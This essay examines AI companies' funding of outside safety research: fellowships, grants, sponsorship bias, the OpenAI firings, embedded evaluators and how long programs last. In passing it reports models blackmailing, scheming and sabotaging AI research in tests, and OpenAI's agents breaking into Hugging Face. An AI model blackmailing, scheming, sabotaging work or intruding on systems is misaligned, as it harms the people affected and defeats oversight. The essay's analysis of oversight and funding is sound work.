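Most fellows don't join the company that funded them. If they stay in AI safety, other employers get trained people at no cost. Anthropic's pilot mainly sought career-changers, so some fellows were new to the field. When the company hires someone who used to write advertising software, it draws that person from the advertising industry rather than from another AI safety employer.

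The people MATS interviewed described many talented juniors trying to enter the field and too few senior researchers to supervise them. In an earlier forum post, Kidd wrote that without MATS, junior researchers would apply for grants and move to a research hub, "hoping that a mentor responds to their emails". If he is right, a company that supplies both the money and the mentor creates a place for a junior researcher that wouldn't otherwise exist.

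The most widely cited evidence for programs of this kind is a 2023 survey by Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. It asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had shaped their careers. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a Coefficient Giving staff member reports that 60% of respondents listed a program or organization her team funded among their four main influences. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* uses the survey to argue that AI safety would not have grown nearly as much without such efforts.

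I don't think the survey is strong enough evidence for that conclusion. It left out most of the people who attended a program and then did something else, so it can't show how often programs work. The funder was evaluating its own grants, and 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, was one of the organizations respondents named most often. People also aren't very good at judging what they would otherwise have done. And the survey is from 2023, before Anthropic's fellowship or OpenAI's current one existed.

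### The case that they draw people away

A fellow who already has an alignment background might otherwise have joined a nonprofit, a university or a government institute, and those employers find it hard to compete on pay. Kidd estimated that research scientists at FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, earned between $100,000 and $170,000, perhaps half of what a junior engineer gets at a frontier lab. Nonprofits also can't offer shares. He named METR, which evaluates AI models, as an exception on pay, at over $300,000 for most roles.

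The company also chooses first. If it hires the best third of its fellows, the two-thirds who go elsewhere may include hardly any of the few who can already lead a project without supervision. Other organizations say these are the people they lack.

Kidd said that Anthropic's Alignment Science team was tripling in size every year, and cited an estimate that the whole field was growing by about 25%. If both are roughly right, the team's share of the field's researchers is rising quickly. It could be hiring most of the newcomers rather than taking researchers from other safety organizations, but that would still leave other employers competing for a smaller share of the people available.

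Some critics think joining a lab wastes a safety researcher's time. A commenter on *Talent needs in technical AI safety* argued that junior staff at OpenAI have almost no power to improve the company, make it look responsible by being there, and could do more good elsewhere. That seems too strong for Anthropic's fellows, since some of their work has become part of the company's safeguards. But even the Coefficient Giving essay, which strongly favours training programs, claims many recent hires at Anthropic's safety teams and several nonprofits would have more impact founding or helping to lead organizations that bring people into the field.

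Losing senior people may be more serious, because several juniors lose their supervisor each time one leaves a university or nonprofit. Larkin lists a new Anthropic residency for established technical leaders, which lasts six weeks to six months. MATS has its own residency for researchers with independent plans, which lasts six to 24 months and pays between $155,000 and $285,000 a year. The MATS residency is a serious alternative to a lab job, but it takes at most 30 people a year.

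Governments can also lose potential hires to the labs, because a company fellowship introduces people mainly to the company. An independent program gives public employers a chance to meet candidates too. GovAI, a research organization that trains people in AI policy, reports that its 2025 alumni went to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute, among other places.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

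The best available test would compare fellows with applicants who were narrowly rejected. The two groups should have similar abilities and ambitions, so differences in their later careers would mostly be due to the program.

In the table below, 35 of every 100 fellows join Anthropic, as the company's figures suggest. All the other numbers are invented. The last two columns show what researchers might find if they traced 100 narrowly rejected applicants two years later.

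| Employer after two years | Fellows | Near misses, if the program mostly enlarges the field | Near misses, if it mostly draws people away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35 | 10 | 10 |
| Other AI safety employers | 35 | 40 | 55 |
| Outside AI safety | 30 | 50 | 35 |

If the results matched the middle column of numbers, the program would have added 20 people to the field, and other safety employers would have lost five. If they matched the last column, it would have added five, and the other employers would have lost 20. Anthropic's conversion rate would be 35% in both cases, so we can't use it to tell whether the program mainly adds people to the field or draws them away from other safety employers.

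Even this test wouldn't show how much a nonprofit loses when a fellow turns down a job there. An applicant who narrowly missed the fellowship may take the job instead, and the nonprofit then loses only the difference in quality between the two. Researchers would also have to ask employers whether they filled the job, how long it took, and whether they were happy with the person they hired. Asking each new Anthropic hire which other offers they had would be quicker and would show directly which employers had lost them.

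MATS could probably run the main comparison. For its summer 2026 cohort, mentors ranked their applicants, made offers to those at the top and put others on a waiting list, so it has a record of who narrowly missed out. Anthropic rejects so many people that it should also have many such applicants. Kidd wrote that an independent team's analysis would be better than an internal one, but neither organization appears to have published an analysis of either kind.

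## Whether company money changes what researchers study and publish

A fellow who hopes for a job at the company that funds them has a reason not to embarrass it, and so does a professor who wants a second grant. Neither has to fake anything for the money to make a difference. A company can affect research through:

- the topics it funds
- its control over results before publication
- the money or access a researcher will need from it later
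- self-censorship, when researchers avoid a subject without anyone asking them to

### Choice of topic

Company funding can change what a field publishes without changing any researcher's views. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds honest researchers whose methods or views happen to suit it and doesn't interfere with their work. Suppose ten labs study whether a product's design harms people, ten study how users can protect themselves, and each lab publishes two papers a year. If company money lets each lab in the second group publish four, the share of the field's papers about how users can protect themselves rises from half to two-thirds, even though no one has written anything false.

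Something similar happened in cardiology. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, drug companies funded researchers whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective. The funding often made those researchers prominent.

Companies that fund alignment research openly choose topics. Anthropic wants its fellows' projects to be "aligned with our research priorities". OpenAI advised applicants for its Fast Grants to explain why their work "matters for AGI alignment". OpenAI's Safety Fellowship did not list OpenAI's compliance with its own safety commitments as a priority area, though an applicant might have fitted that under "ethics".

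OpenAI published more detailed criteria for a program outside alignment, which offered $5 million for research on how AI affects teenagers (*Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development*, 2026). Reviewers consider whether a project "complements OpenAI's internal research agenda" and may prefer research involving ChatGPT. They also consider whether it can produce trustworthy findings "regardless of whether those findings are favorable to providers of AI products". A study that found ChatGPT was harming teenagers could meet all these criteria. But applicants can't know how reviewers will weigh the criteria, and some will probably avoid projects that might produce findings unfavorable to OpenAI.

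A company that gives the money as a gift can still influence research, because it has already chosen the topic and the recipient. Letting an outside body choose the projects, as the Alignment Project does, is a much better protection.

### Control over results before publication

Companies' published terms on publication differ a lot. OpenAI expected Fast Grants recipients to "publish or otherwise make publicly available the results of their research". For the teen grants, it encourages publication but doesn't require it. Those grantees must send OpenAI an update in early 2027, with early findings where appropriate, but the announced terms don't give the company power to block a paper. Grantees may also have to sign a further agreement, whose terms OpenAI didn't set out in the announcement.

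Grantees can own their research and still need the funder's approval to publish it. Thinking Machines Lab claims no ownership of its grantees' results, but some of their papers need its written approval. OpenAI tells applicants in the terms of its Cybersecurity Grant Program, "You retain ownership of all intellectual property in your proposal," but that doesn't settle who can publish what.

Evaluators who test models for a company often accept tighter control than grantees because they handle its secrets. METR (2026), for example, tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and reported that "OpenAI's comms and legal team required review and approval of this post". Lawyers have an obvious reason to check for confidential information, but it is less clear why communications staff should have to approve a safety evaluation.

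### Dependence on future money or access

A company has more influence over a researcher if it pays in instalments or decides after two months whether to extend a fellowship, because it can still withhold money. Paying the full sum at the start or firmly committing to several years of funding limits this influence.

Losing access to a company's platform or data can be worse for researchers than losing its money. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that X told some researchers to delete all the data they had collected from it or pay $42,000 a month. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose project collected data without the company's authorization.

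Mezha's *Провідні дослідники штучного інтелекту вважають, що OpenAI, Meta та інші великі компанії*, a Ukrainian summary of a 2024 *Washington Post* report, describes an open letter in which more than 100 AI researchers asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others for a "safe harbour", meaning legal and technical protection for testing models without permission. They worried that companies might ban their accounts or sue them for such research.

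Researchers who use API credits depend on the same company for both support and the model they study. A funder could promise not to withdraw access over unfavorable findings. Researchers can also protect themselves by using open-weight models, which nobody can switch off once downloaded.

### Self-censorship

Self-censorship is the hardest of these effects to detect, because a researcher who drops an idea before writing it down leaves no rejected proposal or blocked paper. No contract can prevent it, but a funder can make it less likely by stating in writing that it welcomes unfavorable findings, and researchers can help by getting money from more than one source.

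Disclosure at least lets readers account for possible bias, but researchers in neighbouring fields often fail to disclose. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the high-profile papers on social media had identifiable ties to industry, but only one in five disclosed any. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think this usually comes from lax norms and a belief that the ties don't matter, more than from a wish to hide them.

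A company can make up for poor disclosure by publishing a list of the people it funds. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published one for the Fast Grants, so readers can't easily check whether an alignment paper's author received a grant.

### What drug trials show

The best evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine, where researchers run many similar trials and usually declare who paid. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes the usual method, in which analysts collect trials of one type of treatment, group them by funding source, and compare the outcomes.

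Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored trials with trials funded in other ways. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials. The review reported the differences as risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 trials with other funding had favorable results, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored trials would.

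| Outcome in company-sponsored studies, compared with others | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable results on whether the product works | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Favorable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Favorable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 | Very low |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 | Not given in the summary |

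The estimate for harms is too uncertain to be useful. Company-sponsored studies were less likely to reach conclusions that matched their data (last row), which suggests that some of the bias enters when researchers interpret their results.

The standard checks for bias did not explain the difference. Company-sponsored trials did about as well as others on most of them, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. But even a well-run trial can be set up to favor the sponsor's product, for example by comparing a new drug with too low a dose of an old one. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the framing of questions, design, conduct, analysis and reporting as ways a sponsor can influence a study.

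Cochrane's reviewers conclude that sponsorship "leads to" more favorable results. Comparing sponsored trials with others can't quite establish that on its own, because companies may be good at picking drugs that work and may pay mostly for trials they expect to succeed. Even so, the difference in results is large enough that a reader should want to know who paid for a trial.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry funding. The results favored the sponsor in 279 of the 303 trials funded only by industry (92%) and in 85 of the 106 that also had other funders (80%). Shared funding may therefore reduce the bias, although the two groups of trials could differ in other ways.

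*Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, a review of 67 trials of additives to infant formula, found no significant link between funding and conclusions. This is very weak evidence against the Cochrane result. Conclusions were positive in 32 of 40 industry-funded trials (80%) and 7 of 11 trials with other declared funding (64%), a ratio of 1.26, which is close to Cochrane's 1.34 for conclusions. With only 11 trials in one group, the review could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

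Technology companies can also affect results through their choices about statistics. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare several studies by Meta's researchers and their collaborators. In one, on Facebook's benefits for well-being, the researchers accepted results with a p-value below 0.1. (The p-value is the chance of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect.) In another, on possible political harms, they corrected the p-values for the number of things they tested, which makes a chance finding less likely to pass. That study found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015 before the correction and 0.076 after it. The researchers treated this result as not significant, though it would have passed the 0.1 threshold used in the well-being study.

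The stricter standard is sound, and separate teams may have had their own reasons for their choices. But if a company uses loose standards to study benefits and strict ones to study harms, its products will look better than they are.

### Evidence from AI research

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), the best-known study of company money in AI, compares technology companies with the tobacco industry. It used public CVs and websites to find out which computer science research faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley had received a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies, including Google and OpenAI.

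Of the 149 professors whose funding could be determined, 77 (52%) had received money from one of the companies. Among those who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 of 33 (58%) had. That count rises to 32 of 33 if it includes professors whose doctorates a company had helped fund or who had ever worked for one.

These figures are incomplete because Abdalla and Abdalla couldn't determine the funding of another 118 professors, so the true share for the whole group could be anywhere from 29% to 73%. They also counted any award at any point in a career, so a small prize from 15 years ago counts the same as a large current grant.

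The paper's table shows that 58% of AI professors with known funding (48 of 83) had received company money. The share was the same among those who had published on ethics, so the comparison doesn't suggest that companies singled out ethics researchers. Companies may have been funding AI research in general.

The study's biggest limitation is that it measured who received money, not what they wrote. It can show that many academics had a conflict of interest, but it did not compare results, as Cochrane did. Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that the companies intended to influence academics, and they note that the tobacco industry's intentions became clear only when lawsuits exposed its internal documents. They also concede that the comparison with tobacco is "polarizing and imperfect", partly because people generally think technology companies have done more good than harm.

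Academics who read early versions of Abdalla and Abdalla's paper objected that peer review would protect research from its funders. The two replied that medicine had peer review too. The Cochrane review supports them, since the standard checks for bias didn't explain why sponsored trials reported more favorable results. Abdalla and Abdalla also point out that Google itself has cited funding as a reason to question research, when Oracle, a rival, funded a group whose research was critical of Google.

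More recent studies are broader but don't show whether company money changes what researchers study and publish. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found a conflict of interest in one in three peer-reviewed papers on language technology, but took no position on whether this did any harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) draws on Abdalla and Abdalla's work to argue that AI companies influence the evidence available to governments. It reports that one policy paper had 17 authors, five of whom had company affiliations they didn't disclose there. The complaint is fair, but it concerns political advice more than funded research.

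The study closest to AI safety is *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a set of expert interviews. Some interviewees doubted the rigour and neutrality of research by companies. One, a policy manager at a nonprofit research organization, responds by funding student fellowships at universities. Another thought AI safety researchers were prejudiced against universities. These opinions are useful, but no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the findings of company-funded and other alignment research.

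### How far the drug findings carry over

When a drug company pays for a late trial, it can no longer change the drug, and a bad result may mean it can't sell it. An AI company can often fix a flaw it learns about before release, and would much rather hear about it from a grantee than from a customer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against "blind spots" as one reason for using outside testers, which is plausible given this incentive.

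Research that looks for fixable flaws is probably less biased than drug trials. The incentives are more like a drug company's when researchers test whether a model is safe enough to release, or whether safeguards the company has already advertised work, because the company may lose months of sales if the answer is no. The same applies to research suggesting that the company's whole approach to alignment will fail.

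Researchers could also be biased toward alarming results. Such results get them attention, and a company may not mind people hearing that its model is powerful enough to be dangerous.

It would be a mistake to apply Cochrane's 1.27 to alignment papers, since most alignment research is closer to laboratory science than to a clinical trial. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that less is known about how industry money affects basic research, though it calls the available evidence "not reassuring".

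### Papers that embarrass the sponsor

Researchers supported by a company have published unfavorable findings about that company's models. Anthropic's fellows reported blackmail by models, including Anthropic's own. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI and the outside evaluator Apollo Research reported behavior consistent with scheming in controlled tests of frontier models.

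Evaluators, though not grantees, provide further examples. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a finding that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models, and says that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Even in a post that OpenAI's communications staff had to approve, METR warned that the main measurement depended heavily on how METR handled the results.

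These cases are good evidence that companies don't suppress every unfavorable result. But they can't rule out that researchers avoid some topics, because a topic that everyone avoids produces no papers. Suppose a company doesn't mind research on nine topics, and researchers correctly guess that it would strongly object to research on a tenth. They publish 90 papers on the nine, 30 of which report failures in the company's models. Someone who read all 90 would conclude that the company welcomes criticism and would learn nothing about the tenth topic.

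The kind of bad news also matters. A flaw shared by every major lab's models doesn't put any one lab at a disadvantage. A funded paper arguing that its sponsor broke a safety commitment, or should have delayed a particular release, would be stronger evidence of independence, but such papers are hard to find from any of the main programs. The funding may not be the reason, since alignment researchers mostly study models and seldom study companies.

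OpenAI could help settle the question by letting an independent researcher compare the funded and rejected proposals among the 2,700 it received for the Fast Grants. The researcher could check whether proposals critical of the company did worse than others of similar quality, and whether anyone submitted such proposals at all. If no one did, that would be some evidence of self-censorship.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

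Two disputes in autumn 2026 show how OpenAI dealt with outsiders when the subject was sensitive. Neither involved a grant.

In October OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety and alignment: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, gives both sides' accounts of the firings. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a software company. Korbak was the technical contact for the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research.

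Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Korbak wrote that he was told he had lost his job over how he communicated with METR, but was given no details and nothing in writing. Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT staff to disconnect it. The three called the reasons pretexts and warned that the firings were having a chilling effect on their former colleagues.

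OpenAI said that each of the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also released an internal memo in which a research leader agreed with the three about the value of outside evaluation and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the policies and the evidence. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. Either way, colleagues who aren't sure which conversations are allowed will probably have fewer of them.

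That could also affect OpenAI's external programs. For example, a nervous mentor in the Safety Fellowship might tell a fellow less about which problems matter inside the company, although there is no public evidence that this has happened.

### The embedded assessors

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and critics quickly objected that the access fell well short of what Altman had promised.

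Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, NPR report, Boise State Public Radio). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could often approve the members of an assessment team and choose which staff they spoke to. The magazine disclosed that its parent company has sued OpenAI.

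The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the assessments but noted that none would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This is another example of the problem of which topics get studied. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Depending on the assessment, assessors can use unreleased models, source code and training data, which is far more than OpenAI's safety fellows get. This is a reasonable defence of a first attempt, but a weaker answer to people who took Altman's promise literally.

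The agreements also differ in how much they protect the assessors' independence. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It also hopes to do a second assessment with broader access in early 2027, which it could lose if the first goes badly. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and *The Information* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

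Apollo has better terms for publishing. It will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable", and Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. The main weakness is that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

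Thinking Machines Lab could copy Apollo's redaction clause into its credit grants. The lab could still protect its secrets, and grantees would no longer have to wonder whether it might block a paper for being embarrassing.

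## How long the programs last and how much of the promised money is accounted for

Companies rarely announce that a program has ended. Usually they just don't open another round, so outsiders have to use old web pages and tax returns to work out whether the program is still running and where the money went.

### Three smaller schemes

In 2018, five years before the Fast Grants, OpenAI had two programs for training outsiders, neither specifically about alignment.

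The OpenAI Fellows, some of whom came from fields such as theoretical physics, worked inside the company's research teams. The program was much like Anthropic's later fellowship, but smaller. OpenAI reported that all six members of the summer 2018 class wrote or contributed to papers, and that it was hiring some of them. By then a second class had started and OpenAI was choosing a third, but it's unclear when the program ended.

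The OpenAI Scholars program paid people from underrepresented groups to study deep learning and complete a project with a mentor. It began with eight scholars in 2018. For the 2019 class, OpenAI offered $7,500 a month for three months. At that rate, stipends for eight scholars would total $180,000, which is less than two Anthropic fellows cost now. By the fourth class, the program lasted six months and its topics included AI safety (OpenAI, 2021). OpenAI had promised another class in 2018 and again in 2020, and it kept both promises. It seems to have run no class after 2021 and to have given no notice that the program had closed.

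In mid-2024 Anthropic offered to fund outside organizations to build evaluations of AI models, because existing tests were too simple or had solutions online, according to AIwire's *Anthropic Pushes for Third-Party AI Model Evaluations* (2024). The Stack lists three areas: tests for Anthropic's own safety levels, better measures of capability and safety, and tools for developing evaluations. Anthropic needs such tests to decide which protections a model requires. It's unclear whom the company funded, how much it paid, or whether the offer is still open.

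### The record so far

The table lists these schemes alongside the programs from earlier sections. Money counts as traced if public documents link a sum to named recipients, even if they don't show how much each one got.

| Program | First announced | Rounds | Last sign of activity | Sum announced | Sum traced | Results reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Fellows | 2018 | At least 2 | Second class under way after summer 2018 | None found | None | Yes, papers and projects |
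| OpenAI Scholars | 2018 | 4 | Final projects, May 2021 | No total found | None | Yes, projects |
| AI Safety Fund | October 2023 | 2 | Second cohort named, December 2025 | Over $10 million | Over $5 million | In part: two benchmarks |
| OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants | December 2023 | 1 | Oxford's announcement, November 2024 | $10 million | $4.9 million | No |
| Google Academic Research Awards, safety topics | 2024 | 2 | 2025 awards | No total; up to $100,000 each in 2025 | Recipients named, amounts not | None found |
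| Anthropic evaluations initiative | Mid-2024 | 1 known | Mid-2024 | None found | None | None found |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | December 2024 | 5 cohorts scheduled by September 2026 | Next cohort due January 2027 | No total | Many fellows named, amounts not | Yes, papers and tools |
| The Alignment Project | July 2025 | 1 | Repeat in 2026 called "unlikely", August 2026 | £27 million | £27 million | Too early |
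| OpenAI Foundation AI resilience grants | October 2025 | 1 known | Grants being finalized, 2026 | Over $130 million, across four areas | None | No |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | April 2026 | 1 | Running until February 2027 | No total | None | Due February 2027 |
| Google DeepMind joint call | June 2026 | 1 | Applications closed, August 2026 | Up to $10 million | None | Too early |
| Thinking Machines safety grants | August 2026 | 1 | Applications closed, September 2026 | Up to $50,000 in credits each | None | Too early |

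Announced sums are a poor guide to what a company spends. Anthropic has never given a total for its fellowship, but if its 200 or so fellows cost an average of $100,000 each in stipends and compute, it has spent about $20 million. That is twice the amount announced for the Fast Grants, although some of it went to fellows who don't work on safety.

Money that can't be traced may still have been paid. About half the Fast Grants money is traceable, mainly because American charities have to list their larger grants, while companies don't. In its nonprofit's tax return for 2023, OpenAI claimed to have provided over $15 million that year in grants and API credits to nonprofits and researchers. The nonprofit paid out only $2.6 million in grants, so more than $12 million must have come from the business.

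In the same return, the nonprofit reported grants to individuals and to foreign organizations in 2023, so it evidently could itself have paid the Fast Grants awarded to students and the University of Oxford. Those awards are missing from its 2024 filing, so the business or Eric Schmidt more likely paid them directly.

Funders could easily disclose more. Open Philanthropy published the total for one set of alignment grants ($15,700,072) and listed the recipients with their institutions and research directions. The UK AI Security Institute has published a full list of the Alignment Project's awardees.

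Lists like these also let outsiders track researchers from one funder to the next. Surya Ganguli of Stanford, for example, appears on Open Philanthropy's list under interpretability and now co-leads one of the Alignment Project's 60 projects. A short-lived program does much less damage if its researchers can find another funder.

The length of the projects partly excuses the lack of reported results from the Fast Grants. University of Technology Sydney's *OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants*, a notice to the university's researchers, gives that length as one to two years. A two-year project that started in late 2024 would finish in late 2026. If there is still no public accounting by the end of 2027, unfinished work is unlikely to explain it.

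### Why programs end

The simplest reason these programs end is that they run out of money. The Alignment Project awarded all its funds in one round. OpenAI's Fast Grants also had a single budget, so a second round would have needed new money even if the Superalignment team had not been disbanded.

The team's closure made that far less likely, because the people with the best reason to ask for more money had left. Fortune (2024) reported that the team had about 25 people when OpenAI disbanded it, and that the company never fulfilled its promise to give the team 20% of its compute. If so, the outside grantees did better than the team that chose them, which relied on the company to keep allocating it chips.

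After the Meridian Institute, which administered the AI Safety Fund, closed, the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund and named more grantees. An administrator seems to be easier to replace than money or an enthusiastic team.

A program can also change its priorities without ending. Google's academic awards continued in 2026 but funded quantum computing instead of AI safety.

It is not known why the OpenAI Fellows and OpenAI Scholars programs, and possibly Anthropic's evaluations initiative, ended. A company may have folded a program into its ordinary hiring, decided it wasn't working, or lost interest.

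### What seems to help a program survive

Seven of the programs in the table began before 2025. Only Anthropic's fellowship is clearly still taking on new alignment researchers, though the AI Safety Fund probably has some money left.

Anthropic gets papers, new staff and parts of its safeguards from its fellowship. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship could prove just as useful to OpenAI, but Campus Technology noted that the company gave no details of how fellows' findings would affect its product decisions. A useful program can still end, as the OpenAI Fellows scheme did even though its fellows also wrote papers and joined the company.

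A permanent administrator does not guarantee that a grant program will continue. The UK AI Security Institute has staff, expert reviewers and many good proposals left over from the first round, but it expected not to run a similar program in 2026. It can still support the existing grantees, which matters a lot to them.

None of the company programs has an endowment, meaning invested money that can pay for grants every year. Without one, OpenAI's nonprofit had to draw on its savings in 2024. It received almost no contributions and spent almost $7.8 million that year, according to OpenAI, and its net assets fell by a third, to $14.0 million. It could have continued at that rate for about two more years. Its large stake in the company has since removed that limit, but its board can still decide to spend the money on something other than alignment.

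Committing money for several years is a more modest protection. Grants from OpenAI's nonprofit totaled $363,333 in 2022, and its 2024 grants included $333,333 to the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco. The repeated digits suggest a $1 million gift paid in three annual instalments from 2022 to 2024, though this is a guess from two numbers. If it is right, OpenAI funded an outside safety group for three years, longer than any of its later programs has lasted.

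All this rests on a very small sample. Anthropic's fellowship is the only clear survivor, so the sample can't show which of its features, if any, helped it last. Five of the 12 programs in the table began in July 2025 or later and have had little time to fail. Programs that closed quickly also leave few records, so the table may well make company programs look more durable than they are.

### The sums compared with OpenAI's revenue

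OpenAI's annualized revenue, meaning its current monthly revenue multiplied by 12, was about $2 billion in 2023 and over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News (2026) in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*. The company's two largest announced contributions to outside alignment research compare with those figures as follows:

- Fast Grants, 2023: $10 million ÷ $2 billion = 0.5%
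- Alignment Project, 2026: $7.5 million ÷ $20 billion = 0.0375%

The first figure is an upper limit because Schmidt paid part of the $10 million. If he paid half, OpenAI's share was 0.25% of its revenue.

The percentage fell mainly because OpenAI's revenue grew tenfold. If Schmidt did pay half of the Fast Grants, OpenAI's own contribution rose from $5 million to $7.5 million. The second figure also leaves out the Safety Fellowship and anything the OpenAI Foundation gives to alignment researchers. Neither figure includes the salaries and compute of OpenAI's own safety staff.

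A fast-growing AI company may also spend more than it earns, so high revenue doesn't mean it has spare cash. Nobody has established what percentage of revenue a lab should give, and a $450,000 grant pays for the same research whatever the donor's revenue.

The ratios are more useful for judging what OpenAI could afford. At $20 billion a year, the company takes in $7.5 million, the amount of the gift, in a little over three hours, so cost would be an unconvincing explanation for not repeating it. But the company could also cut an expense this small with little internal opposition, because hardly anyone's budget depends on it.

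### Philanthropy and AI share prices

Researchers can avoid depending on a lab's goodwill by taking money from a philanthropy. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is much larger than any of the company programs. It directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, which include global health and animal welfare, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). It was on track to direct $2 billion in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

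In November 2025 Coefficient gave Redwood Research a single grant of $36 million, nearly five times OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project. Redwood later helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that this kind of infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He has an interest in saying so, but it's hard to name a company program that would have paid for it on that scale.

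Most of Coefficient's money has come from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In a piece published by Stanford PACS, Stanford University's center on philanthropy, Tuna says the couple are approaching a "spend-down rate", a pace that would eventually use up their fortune. Substantial further growth would therefore have to come from other donors, who gave over $200 million through Coefficient in 2025.

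Many of the new donors may be people who got rich from AI. As of September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were planning to list on the stock market. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the listings would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If donors gave away 10% of that a year, they would give $37 billion annually, which Berger rounds to about $40 billion. He compares this to four or five Gates Foundations, though it would be less than a tenth of all American giving.

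The estimate covers donations to every cause, and it assumes that both listings go ahead and that donors spend unusually fast. But even 1% of $37 billion would be $370 million a year, or 37 times the total announced budget of the Fast Grants.

The labs wouldn't control this money, but the amount would still depend on their success. Stan (2026) describes independent scrutiny of frontier AI as becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations" in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Suppose an Anthropic employee puts $10 million of shares into a charitable fund that gives away 10% of its value each year. If the share price halves before the fund sells, its annual giving falls from $1 million to $500,000. A research group could lose half its grant even though nobody at Anthropic objected to its work.

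Different sources of money could also shrink at the same time. A crash in AI shares would reduce the donors' funds and the OpenAI Foundation's assets, and it would give the labs a reason to cut their fellowships. Having one grant from each would therefore give a research group little protection against a crash.

A share price crash might matter less if it happened because AI had stopped improving, since the research would then be less urgent. But prices can also fall because cheaper competitors appear or because a model causes a serious accident. After an accident, safety research would be badly needed while its funding was shrinking.

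Like the OpenAI Foundation, donors who own AI shares have a financial reason to avoid funding work that could lower the shares' value. Berger says Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that Anthropic's donors are separate individuals. That makes coordinated pressure unlikely, but people who own shares in the same company still have a similar interest in the price.

Funds can break most of this link by selling their AI shares soon after a listing and buying a broad mix of investments. Donors who expect the shares to keep rising won't want to sell, and those who kept theirs over the past few years have made large gains. Paying grants several years in advance would also protect the recipients.

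If AI shares halved in value and 1% of the new giving still went to alignment, researchers would get $185 million a year. That is more than all the lab-backed programs in the table, excluding the OpenAI Foundation, have announced since 2023. The greater danger is a sudden drop after research groups have hired people expecting funding to keep growing.
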